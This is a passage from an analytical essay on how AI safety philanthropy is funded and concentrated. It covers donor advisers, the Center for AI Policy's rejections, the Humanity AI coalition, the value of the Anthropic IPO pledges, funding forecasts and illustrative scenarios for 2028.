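| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
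| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and, in some cases, advocacy | No published policy on donations from AI company employees |

METR's rule makes sense for its job, because a company that relies on a METR report to justify releasing a model shouldn't also be paying METR. Under the written rule, METR could still take money from an ordinary engineer with $20 million in shares, although it says it is stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI mostly publishes data and analysis that outsiders can check, so company money is less dangerous there, though a reader comparing two companies' models might still want to know which of them had paid Epoch.

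A strict rule against taking money from anyone with a stake in AI also leaves a group with fewer funders, and some of the largest of those depend on people who invested in AI companies. METR's rule covers companies and executives but not early investors. Extending it to early investors would rule out Moskovitz and Tallinn, and with them most of the money in the field.

Donors can instead give up control over who receives the money, as OpenAI says it did with its gift to the Alignment Project. Recipients still know where some of the money came from, but OpenAI can't cut one of them off for an unwelcome finding. This works only if someone outside the company runs the fund and the company doesn't threaten to stop giving whenever it dislikes a grant.

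### Many donors with one adviser

New donors with unrelated fortunes can still make the same decisions if they ask the same people for advice. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving advised more than 20 individual donors who were giving significant amounts to AI safety. By May 2026, Muehlhauser spoke of dozens. The service is open to anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year. Staff recommend a set of grants every quarter or year, help donors assess opportunities they have found themselves, and introduce them to other experts.

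Suppose 20 donors have $10 million each, and each lets the adviser decide a share d of its giving. The adviser then decides a share d of all the money, and each donor decides (1 − d)/20 of it. The effective number of decision-makers is

1 / (d² + (1 − d)²/20).

| Share of each donor's money that follows the adviser | Effective number of decision-makers |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 20% | 13.9 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
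| 80% | 1.6 |
| All | 1 |

When the donors follow advice for half of their money, they lose more than four-fifths of the diversity, even though each still decides on $5 million alone. Adding another 20 such donors would barely help, because the effective number of independent donors can never exceed 4, however many join.

The calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because an adviser doesn't decide for the donor. Coefficient Giving tailors its recommendations to each donor's interests, and some donors will fund things that Good Ventures won't. A donor who asks for the best conservative think tank has already decided what deserves support and leaves only the judgment of quality to the adviser. But tailored advice can also increase the loss. A wealthy Anthropic employee who dislikes protest movements can ask for a list without any, and an adviser who hopes to win more clients at AI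 companies has little reason to argue.

Outsiders can't easily tell who made a funding decision. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser complained that people misunderstand what Open Philanthropy's staff fund and why. A reader noticed that his clarifications left out Good Ventures and wondered whether Good Ventures was closed to right-of-centre policy work. A rejected applicant may not know whether the experts thought the project was weak or one donor didn't want to pay for it. In the second case, another donor should consider the project, and an adviser with many clients is well placed to arrange that.

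Shared advice saves donors time, as well as giving them the benefit of the staff's experience and private information about grantees. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one corner of technology rarely have time to learn about other problems. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, said that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Without shared advice, many of these donors would probably leave their money where it is for several years. In that case the adviser brings money into the field without adding decision-makers, but does not make funding decisions less diverse than they would otherwise have been.

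Having more advisers would help more than having more clients at Coefficient Giving. Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise donors. Coefficient Giving says it welcomes independent advice from Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and it sends some of its clients to their pooled funds. It has also asked new donors to correct its blind spots, which they can't do if they let it decide for them.

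### A shared outlook and the Center for AI Policy

Separate advisers may still agree because they come from the same movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Transformer found that this was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Many of the nonprofits that check Anthropic's work also employ people who share the movement's outlook.

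The best-documented complaint about this shared outlook comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington. The centre asked Congress to license the most advanced AI systems and require independent audits. Its staff had more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years, and three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. In 2025 he announced that the centre would have to close within 30 days because the usual donors had refused to fund it. The centre closed, and he published the donors' answers.

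| Funder | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Admired its policy ideas but doubted its political skill; set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, partly because of their tax treatment |
| Longview Philanthropy | Thought it did good work, but had more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Sent a form letter; one manager later said the centre blurred the danger of extinction with ordinary AI failures |
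| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Had supported it before; evaluators now preferred other policy groups, and one relied on the opinions of people in Washington |
| Macroscopic | Sent a brief refusal after consulting its advisers |

Green-Lowe argues that these funds prefer research because researchers run them. From the published backgrounds of the five funders' staff, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 people with political experience, close to four to one. He had earlier estimated that the field employs three researchers for every advocate. He also found nobody on the AI safety teams who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. None of the funders scored his application against written criteria, which he had used for years when he ran grant competitions for homelessness services.

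The figure of 5 is a rough estimate. Only one person clearly qualified. Green-Lowe counted five doubtful cases, including jobs that Longview had yet to fill, as half an expert each, and ten people with some minor experience as 15 percent each. He also left out think-tank work on policy unless it involved persuading people directly. But no plausible change to the weights would make political experts the majority.

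He has a stake in the argument, since he lost his organisation and the remedy he proposes is more money for the kind of work it did. A former colleague who shares his views on advocacy says the centre hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and never settled on a direction, and that two members of the founding team left early as a result. After talking to people who knew the funders, the colleague came to think the centre's mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed. Nobody the colleague spoke to thought the centre had done more harm than good.

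Green-Lowe sent his criticism to all five funders a week before publication. Several replied with factual corrections, and one grant manager warned that public complaints would make it harder to recruit politically experienced staff. Another feared that numerical targets would lead groups to pad their records with pointless meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria. Green-Lowe responded with examples from ordinary foundations. By then Open Philanthropy had hired a political expert, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist.

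If five funders each turn down 80 percent of applicants and decide separately, the chance that all five refuse a typical applicant is 33 percent (0.8^5). The centre's five refusals therefore don't show that the funders copied one another or that the centre was unusually weak.

Their reasons also differ. Funders who were just following Open Philanthropy would probably have repeated its doubts about political skill. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager had the opposite worry, that the centre might give up honesty to gain influence. But a common source could still shape several verdicts without any funder knowing it, as the evaluator who relied on people in Washington shows. Green-Lowe believes that many of the people grantmakers consult there are young and fairly new to politics.

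The evidence fits funders rejecting the centre separately, for defensible reasons, at least as well as it fits a shared prejudice. The larger complaint, that funders undervalue advocacy in general, is harder to dismiss. The former colleague guesses that direct lobbying gets about 2.5 percent of AI safety money, but admits that the figure could be several times higher because many political grants are private. Funders have reason to be cautious, because a clumsy campaign is harder to undo than a useless paper. But they can't easily learn whether they have been too cautious, because nobody can observe which laws would have passed if lobbying had been better funded.

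Their caution has not been uniform. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed several lobbying groups, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large contribution to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Advocates aren't the only applicants to receive vague refusals. Apart Research, a research organisation, has complained that Open Philanthropy's reviews lacked depth and gave it little feedback. If each funder wrote its own criteria, outsiders could see whether it holds research and advocacy to the same standard. If all five adopted the same scoring sheet, they would agree even more often than they do now.

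### Humanity AI

One coalition of funders doesn't share this outlook. Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). They include the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Packard and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. Most have long histories outside AI safety, and several of the largest got their money from fortunes made in cars, banking or insurance. According to the Associated Press, the partners coordinate their own grants and also pay into a common fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

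The common fund announced its first grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and another $3 million for a project that will hold discussions in public libraries about how communities should have a say over AI. The recipients include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government; the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties; and the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) opened in September to community-led projects on education, work and the arts.

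A few of these grants come close to AI safety. The Partnership on AI brings companies and critics together to work on common problems, and the Council on Foreign Relations studies AI policy. Neither grant pays for tests of whether a model would resist human control. In the open call, projects that rely on AI models get priority if they use ones that anyone can download and modify. Some AI safety researchers oppose releasing the most capable models that way, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

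If Humanity AI spent its $500 million evenly and all of it counted as AI safety money, it would add $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would fall to 51 percent and the effective number of funders would rise to 3.3. For most safety groups, almost nothing would change in practice, because Humanity AI isn't independently assessing their applications. It might help a group like the Center for AI Policy, whose case for audits and public control of AI companies overlaps with what these foundations already fund. To get the money, such a group would probably have to talk less about extinction and more about jobs and civil rights, which is roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund's manager accused the centre of doing.

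### How far the grantee lists overlap

Comparing the funders' lists of grantees could test their independence directly, but the public records are too patchy to give a reliable figure for overlap in 2025. Longview doesn't publish most of its grants, and the records for Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are incomplete. Established organisations do tend to appear on more than one list. Epoch AI and FAR.AI, for example, have each received money from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

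Overlap of this kind is weak evidence of copying, because two careful funders should both like a good organisation, and many organisations seek a second funder on purpose. A better test would exclude well-known organisations and measure how often one funder backs a new or controversial applicant that another has turned down. PauseAI Global's money from Tallinn and Moskovitz may be such a case, if Coefficient Giving's staff view it the way Elmore says they view PauseAI US. A proper count would require the funders' lists of refusals, which they almost never publish. The Center for AI Policy's rejections by funders are public only because it had closed and had nothing left to lose.

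## Forecasts of how much will come and who will decide

Funding figures so far include little of the largest fortunes promised to charity. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of the company's employees have pledged shares. A small part of this money would make the 2026 figures obsolete. How concentrated funding then becomes depends mainly on whom these donors let choose the grants.

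### What the Anthropic pledges are worth

In March 2026, Transformer made a simple estimate of what the co-founders' pledges were worth. Forbes had estimated that each co-founder held about 1.8 percent of the company, which investors had just valued at $380 billion, so each stake was worth about $6.8 billion. Eighty percent of that is roughly $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion for all seven.

Anthropic has since gone public. It sold shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options and other shares not yet issued, or about $1.1 trillion without them. The sale has closed, and the shares traded above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s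 IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

The company's prospectus also replaced the guess about the co-founders' ownership with their actual shareholdings. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* lists 231 million to 244 million shares for each co-founder, or about 1.69 billion together. Eighty percent of that is 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. So the pledges tripled in value in about eight months, even though each co-founder's stake (about 1.3 percent, counting unissued shares) is smaller than Forbes estimated.

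At $110 a share, the pledges are worth $148 billion. A week earlier the price was about $82, so the pledges gained nearly $38 billion in seven days, as much as Transformer's entire estimate in March.

The co-founders' pledges are only part of what people connected with Anthropic have promised. The employee row below is an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, converted into shares at the $95 price it used.

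| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,348M | $112B | $148B |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847M | $70B | $93B |
| Company's match for employee gifts | 550M | $46B | $61B |
| Employees' pledges | 242M | $20B | $27B |
| **Total** | **2,987M** | **$248B** | **$329B** |

The total is between 17 and 23 percent of the company, depending on whether one counts the unissued shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* gives a consistent figure of roughly 20 percent.

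The Public Benefit Fund is unlikely to do much for outside AI safety groups. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned company that might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the main business. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of Anthropic to the fund for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition would come at $124.50 a share.

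### Employee shares, matching and donor-advised funds

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee gives and one for every share from a newer employee, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million or $2 million. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, takes these terms from plan documents that the company filed with its prospectus.

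Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch's estimate of the pledges implies an average match of about 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must have come from people who qualify for the higher matching rate.

Employees choose the charities for their own gifts, and the match presumably goes to the same charities. Together the gifts and the match come to $66 billion at the offering price. If half of the company's 5,300 employees share it, each would direct about $25 million on average. Early employees must have far more and recent ones far less, and former employees may hold some of the pledges. The average is larger than the 2026 AI safety budget of any one of Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact or Manifund.

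Very little of this wealth has turned into cash. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it arranged a larger sale of up to $6 billion, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers.

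The stock market listing doesn't free the money at once either. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. The co-founders can sell some shares around May but may have to wait until November 2027 to sell the rest. Both periods could end slightly earlier, depending on when the company reports its quarterly results.

Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. An employee puts shares into an account, which settles the tax treatment, and recommends grants from it later. The donor can't take the shares back, which removes the risk of a broken promise. Grants can still be delayed, because no rule requires such an account to pay out anything in a given year. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but people who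 expect AI to transform the world within a few years have an unusual reason to give quickly.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its wealth, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives the usual value of $130 billion for its 26 percent stake, but that figure dates from October 2025. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes. A 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, but nobody has paid that price, and selling new shares would normally shrink the foundation's percentage.

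The $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to give for AI resilience in 2026 is less than 0.1 percent of its $325 billion stake. If the foundation gave away 1 percent of the stake a year, it would have $3.25 billion for all its programmes, well above the total for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. It would need to sell shares to do this, which should become easier if OpenAI also goes public, possibly as early as 2027.

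### From pledges to AI safety grants

Several obstacles could keep these sums from reaching AI safety groups. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the co-founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

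Some observers expect better this time. David Callahan of *Inside Philanthropy* thinks the co-founders will eventually follow through, because there is little else to do with so much money. Leif Wenar, though a harsh critic of effective altruism, also expects Anthropic's people to mostly keep their word.

Anthropic's co-founders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a company they own together has a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to shareholders. Each co-founder can give away up to 98 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the listing and still help decide how to use that vote. Founders elsewhere often delay giving because they would lose influence over their companies, but that reason doesn't apply here.

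Charities could lose more from a fall in Anthropic's share price than from donors breaking their promises. But Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, points out that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. If the company later failed, charities wouldn't have to return money they had already received, which was the worst part of the FTX collapse.

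Much of the money will also go to other causes. Transformer expects some of it to fund political campaigns and some to reach global health through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Anthropic has pledged $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy programme. At least one co-founder will give to a government savings scheme for American children, according to the US treasury secretary. These early gifts are weak evidence of how employees will give privately, since a company going public has its own reasons to please its neighbours. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that effective altruist organisations and AI safety research will be well funded.

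Political money is hard to classify. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Someone who thinks regulation is the best protection against dangerous AI would count the donation as AI safety spending, although it isn't a charitable grant and doesn't appear in Manifund's table.

The calculation below starts with $178 billion, which is what the co-founders' pledges, the employees' pledges and the company's match are worth at the offering price. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, and the percentages are guesses.

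| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that survives broken pledges and price falls | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Part that goes to AI safety | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Years over which donors pay it out | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| **AI safety money per year** | **$0.1B** | **$1.8B** | **$11.4B** |

The middle case would roughly double the field's 2026 total. In that case, 20 percent of the giving goes to AI safety, twice the share of effective altruist giving that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019. That seems reasonable for donors who work at an AI company. The high case is about a hundred times the low one. Only a small part of that spread comes from the share price. Which causes the donors choose and how fast they give matter much more, and they may not have decided either.

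### The published forecasts

Public estimates of the coming money differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | Who made it | What it covers | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Transformer | Anthropic co-founders' pledges, all causes | $37.8B in total | $380B valuation; pledges kept |
| Spring 2026 | A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum | Co-founders, employees and sympathetic investors, all causes | $100B to $200B in total | Valuation of about $850B, with room to rise |
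| May 2026 | Muehlhauser | Dozens of donors, AI safety and governance only | Tens of billions within several years | Donors act on their hopes; includes some investments |
| May 2026 | Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe | Leading American AI companies, all causes | At least $37B a year | Valuations hold; counts intended giving |
| November 2026 | TechCrunch | Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and match, all causes | $156B in total | $95 a share; leaves out the co-founders |

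Ransohoff's $37 billion is an annual amount, unlike Transformer's $37.8 billion, and would total $370 billion over ten years. Her figure comes from what KSL calls "napkin math" and describes what people intend to give. Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025, so she expects AI wealth to add about 6 percent to that.

Only Muehlhauser's forecast is about AI safety. If "tens of billions within several years" means $20 billion over five years, it comes to $4 billion a year, which falls between the middle and high cases above. He has talked to many of the donors, so he may know more about their plans than anyone else who has published a forecast. But he was also trying to recruit grantmakers, and the job is more attractive if a lot of money is coming. Ransohoff's forecast can support a similar conclusion even if donors are much less enthusiastic about AI safety. If 5 percent of her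 $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion a year, as much as philanthropists expected to give it in total in 2026.

Most of these forecasts depended on Anthropic going public, which has now happened. In spring 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of that happening within a year at about 75 percent. The remaining uncertainties are harder to turn into questions with clear answers. One useful question would be how much the co-founders will have paid to working charities, excluding donor-advised funds, by the end of 2028.

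These forecasts already affect how people give. In December 2025 Kaufman reasoned that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own dollars would do more good before it arrived. Coefficient Giving's leaders make a similar argument for growing organisations now. The argument is sound if the money comes on time. If it comes three years late, organisations that have doubled their staff will compete for the same donors as before, and some will have to lay off staff. A cautious organisation can hire for work it would still want to do on its present income, and treat larger plans as provisional until a donor signs.

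### How quickly the field can absorb money

Lewars doubts that a large grantmaking organisation can more than double its giving in a year and still give well. Coefficient Giving is about to test this, since its AI safety commitments are set to nearly triple in 2026.

This shows that a large organisation can approve money that fast, but not that grantees can use it that quickly, since some of the money is for later years. The four grants that Coefficient Giving presented in September come to about $308 million, close to a third of the year's total, and a few very large grants take much less staff time than hundreds of small ones. Coefficient Giving may not find as many organisations of that size in 2027, since it has just funded the best ones it knows.

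The growth in commitments also doesn't settle whether the extra grants are good. Hazell has said that when Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size during 2025, its grants grew nearly in proportion, and each dollar still seemed to do about as much good. That suggests the team had been missing good opportunities for lack of staff. But this was insiders' judgement of grants too recent to have produced much, and the increase started from a low level.

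If Lewars's limit applies to the whole field, giving could rise from $1.85 billion in 2026 to at most $3.7 billion in 2027 and $7.4 billion in 2028. The middle case above is well below that limit. The high case exceeds it in 2028, so some of that money would have to be given later or go to other causes.

People are probably the tighter limit. If an AI safety worker costs $400,000 a year, including office space and ordinary computing, $5 billion would pay for 12,500, about nine times the 1,400 Abramovitch counted. Training programmes can't produce that many in two years. The field could recruit experienced people from universities and industry, as the Alignment Project tried to do, but these recruits would need time to learn the subject and someone to direct them.

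Computing power could absorb much more money. A group that automates part of its research can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing without hiring anyone, and Resolution's conditional $52 million depends partly on such needs. If automated safety research works well, the shortage of people will limit spending much less. A grantmaker would still have to judge whether the work was good, perhaps with fewer experts available to check it.

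Other causes are easier to expand. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. It found that many recipients lacked the mobile phones needed to receive the money, so it raised funds for a supply chain that can provide phones for about $15 each. A donor who wants to give quickly could give GiveDirectly $100 million and have a fair idea of what will happen. If AI safety groups can't offer anything comparable, part of the money meant for them may go to global poverty, which many of these donors also care about.

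### Three illustrations for 2028

By 2028 all the restrictions on selling Anthropic shares will have ended, so the co-founders will be able to give on a large scale. Who decides where the money goes will depend on how they and Anthropic's employees organise their giving. The scenarios below are illustrations and use invented shares of funding. The effective number of funders follows from the same formula as before.

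| | Donors delegate to existing advisers | Co-founders set up foundations | Most money waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety giving in 2028 | $5B | $5B | $2.5B |
| Coefficient Giving | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| Co-founders' own foundations | None | Four with 12% each | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | 10% | 8% | 15% |
| Longview | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Others | Five with 3% each | Four with 2% each | Ten with 2% each |
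| **Effective number of funders** | **2.5** | **6.3** | **2.9** |

**Donors delegate.** In this scenario the field grows 2.7-fold and becomes more concentrated than in 2026. Busy employees with $10 million or $25 million each turn to Coefficient Giving and Longview. Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, already expects something similar, and told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more to his organisation than knowing the donors. Moskovitz and Tuna have also moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so the listing could give their advisers more money to direct even without new clients.

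The first three premises hold best here. Good judges remain scarce, and most of them work for one team that can see what it is funding, so double funding is rare. That team can also create organisations that fit together. But its refusal doesn't reliably stop a project, because any client can ignore the advice and fund a cheap one alone. Whether the premise about fast, large bets holds depends on the contracts. Moskovitz and Tuna have spent more than a decade learning to trust their staff. A hundred new clients who want to approve each grant could make Coefficient Giving slower than it is now, while a pooled fund that its staff control would preserve its ability to make large bets quickly.

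An early sign would be a sharp rise in the share of Coefficient Giving's money that comes from outside Good Ventures, from about 15 percent in 2024. Another would be large employee gifts to its AI fund or Longview's soon after May 2027. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving might "grow a lot" but that he does not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". If he is right, this scenario overstates Coefficient Giving's share.

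**Co-founders set up foundations.** Each co-founder's pledge was worth about $16 billion at the offering price, more than Moskovitz's whole fortune, which Transformer put at roughly $10 billion in March. Someone with that much money can afford an expert staff. To give the $600 million a year assumed in the table, a co-founder would need to give away a tenth of the pledge, or $1.6 billion, each year and put three-eighths of that into AI safety. Most foundations give more slowly, but Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg both set up their philanthropies around the time Facebook went public, while they were still busy with their careers.

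Judges would be even scarcer, since four new employers would be looking for them at once, but they would no longer work as one team. The other premises would not favour a single funder as clearly either. The four co-founders see each other at work, so they could easily compare plans and avoid most double funding if they chose to. Each could pay for active grantmaking, although nobody would make the new organisations fit together. Each could also make a large bet quickly, without an adviser's permission. The unilateralist's curse would be at its worst, because a project that Coefficient Giving refused could seek substantial funding from at least four other sources.

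The effective number of 6.3 assumes that the four foundations decide separately. If they all followed the same adviser, they would count as one funder with 48 percent of the money, and the number would fall to 3.0, the same as in 2026. Who runs the new foundations and where they find their staff will therefore be signs of their independence. They would seem less independent if all four hired their directors from Coefficient Giving, or if their first lists of grants were identical.

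**Most of the money stays unspent.** In this scenario, employees put their shares into donor-advised funds in 2027 but don't get around to recommending grants. The co-founders are busy with their company and put off working out the details of their giving. Despite enormous pledges, funding for AI safety groups grows only moderately, and most of the growth comes from funders they already know.

All five premises would then hold about as well as they did in 2026. Coefficient Giving would keep its position because the other donors had done nothing, which isn't evidence that it deserves to. Funding gaps could get worse if existing funders turned down projects because they believed an Anthropic employee would soon pay for them. Over time, a funder's refusal would also become less likely to stop a small, risky project, since thousands of people would have accounts from which they could fund it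 in a few days.

In this scenario, donor-advised fund providers would report record contributions after May 2027 while AI safety groups reported few new donors. The scenario would become much more likely if, by the end of November 2027, the co-founders hadn't named recipients or hired anyone to find them. A distribution timetable for the Public Benefit Fund would be less informative, since most of its money may go elsewhere.

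A mixture is more plausible than any of the three alone. Employees have the strongest reasons to delegate or wait, because few can justify hiring staff. Co-founders have enough money for foundations but little time until they step back from the company. If two co-founders set up foundations with 12 percent of the money each, and Coefficient Giving had 45 percent, Longview 11 percent, the OpenAI Foundation 10 percent and five others 2 percent each, the effective number of funders would be 3.9. The field would be somewhat less concentrated than in 2026, but Coefficient Giving would still be almost four times as large as the next largest funder.
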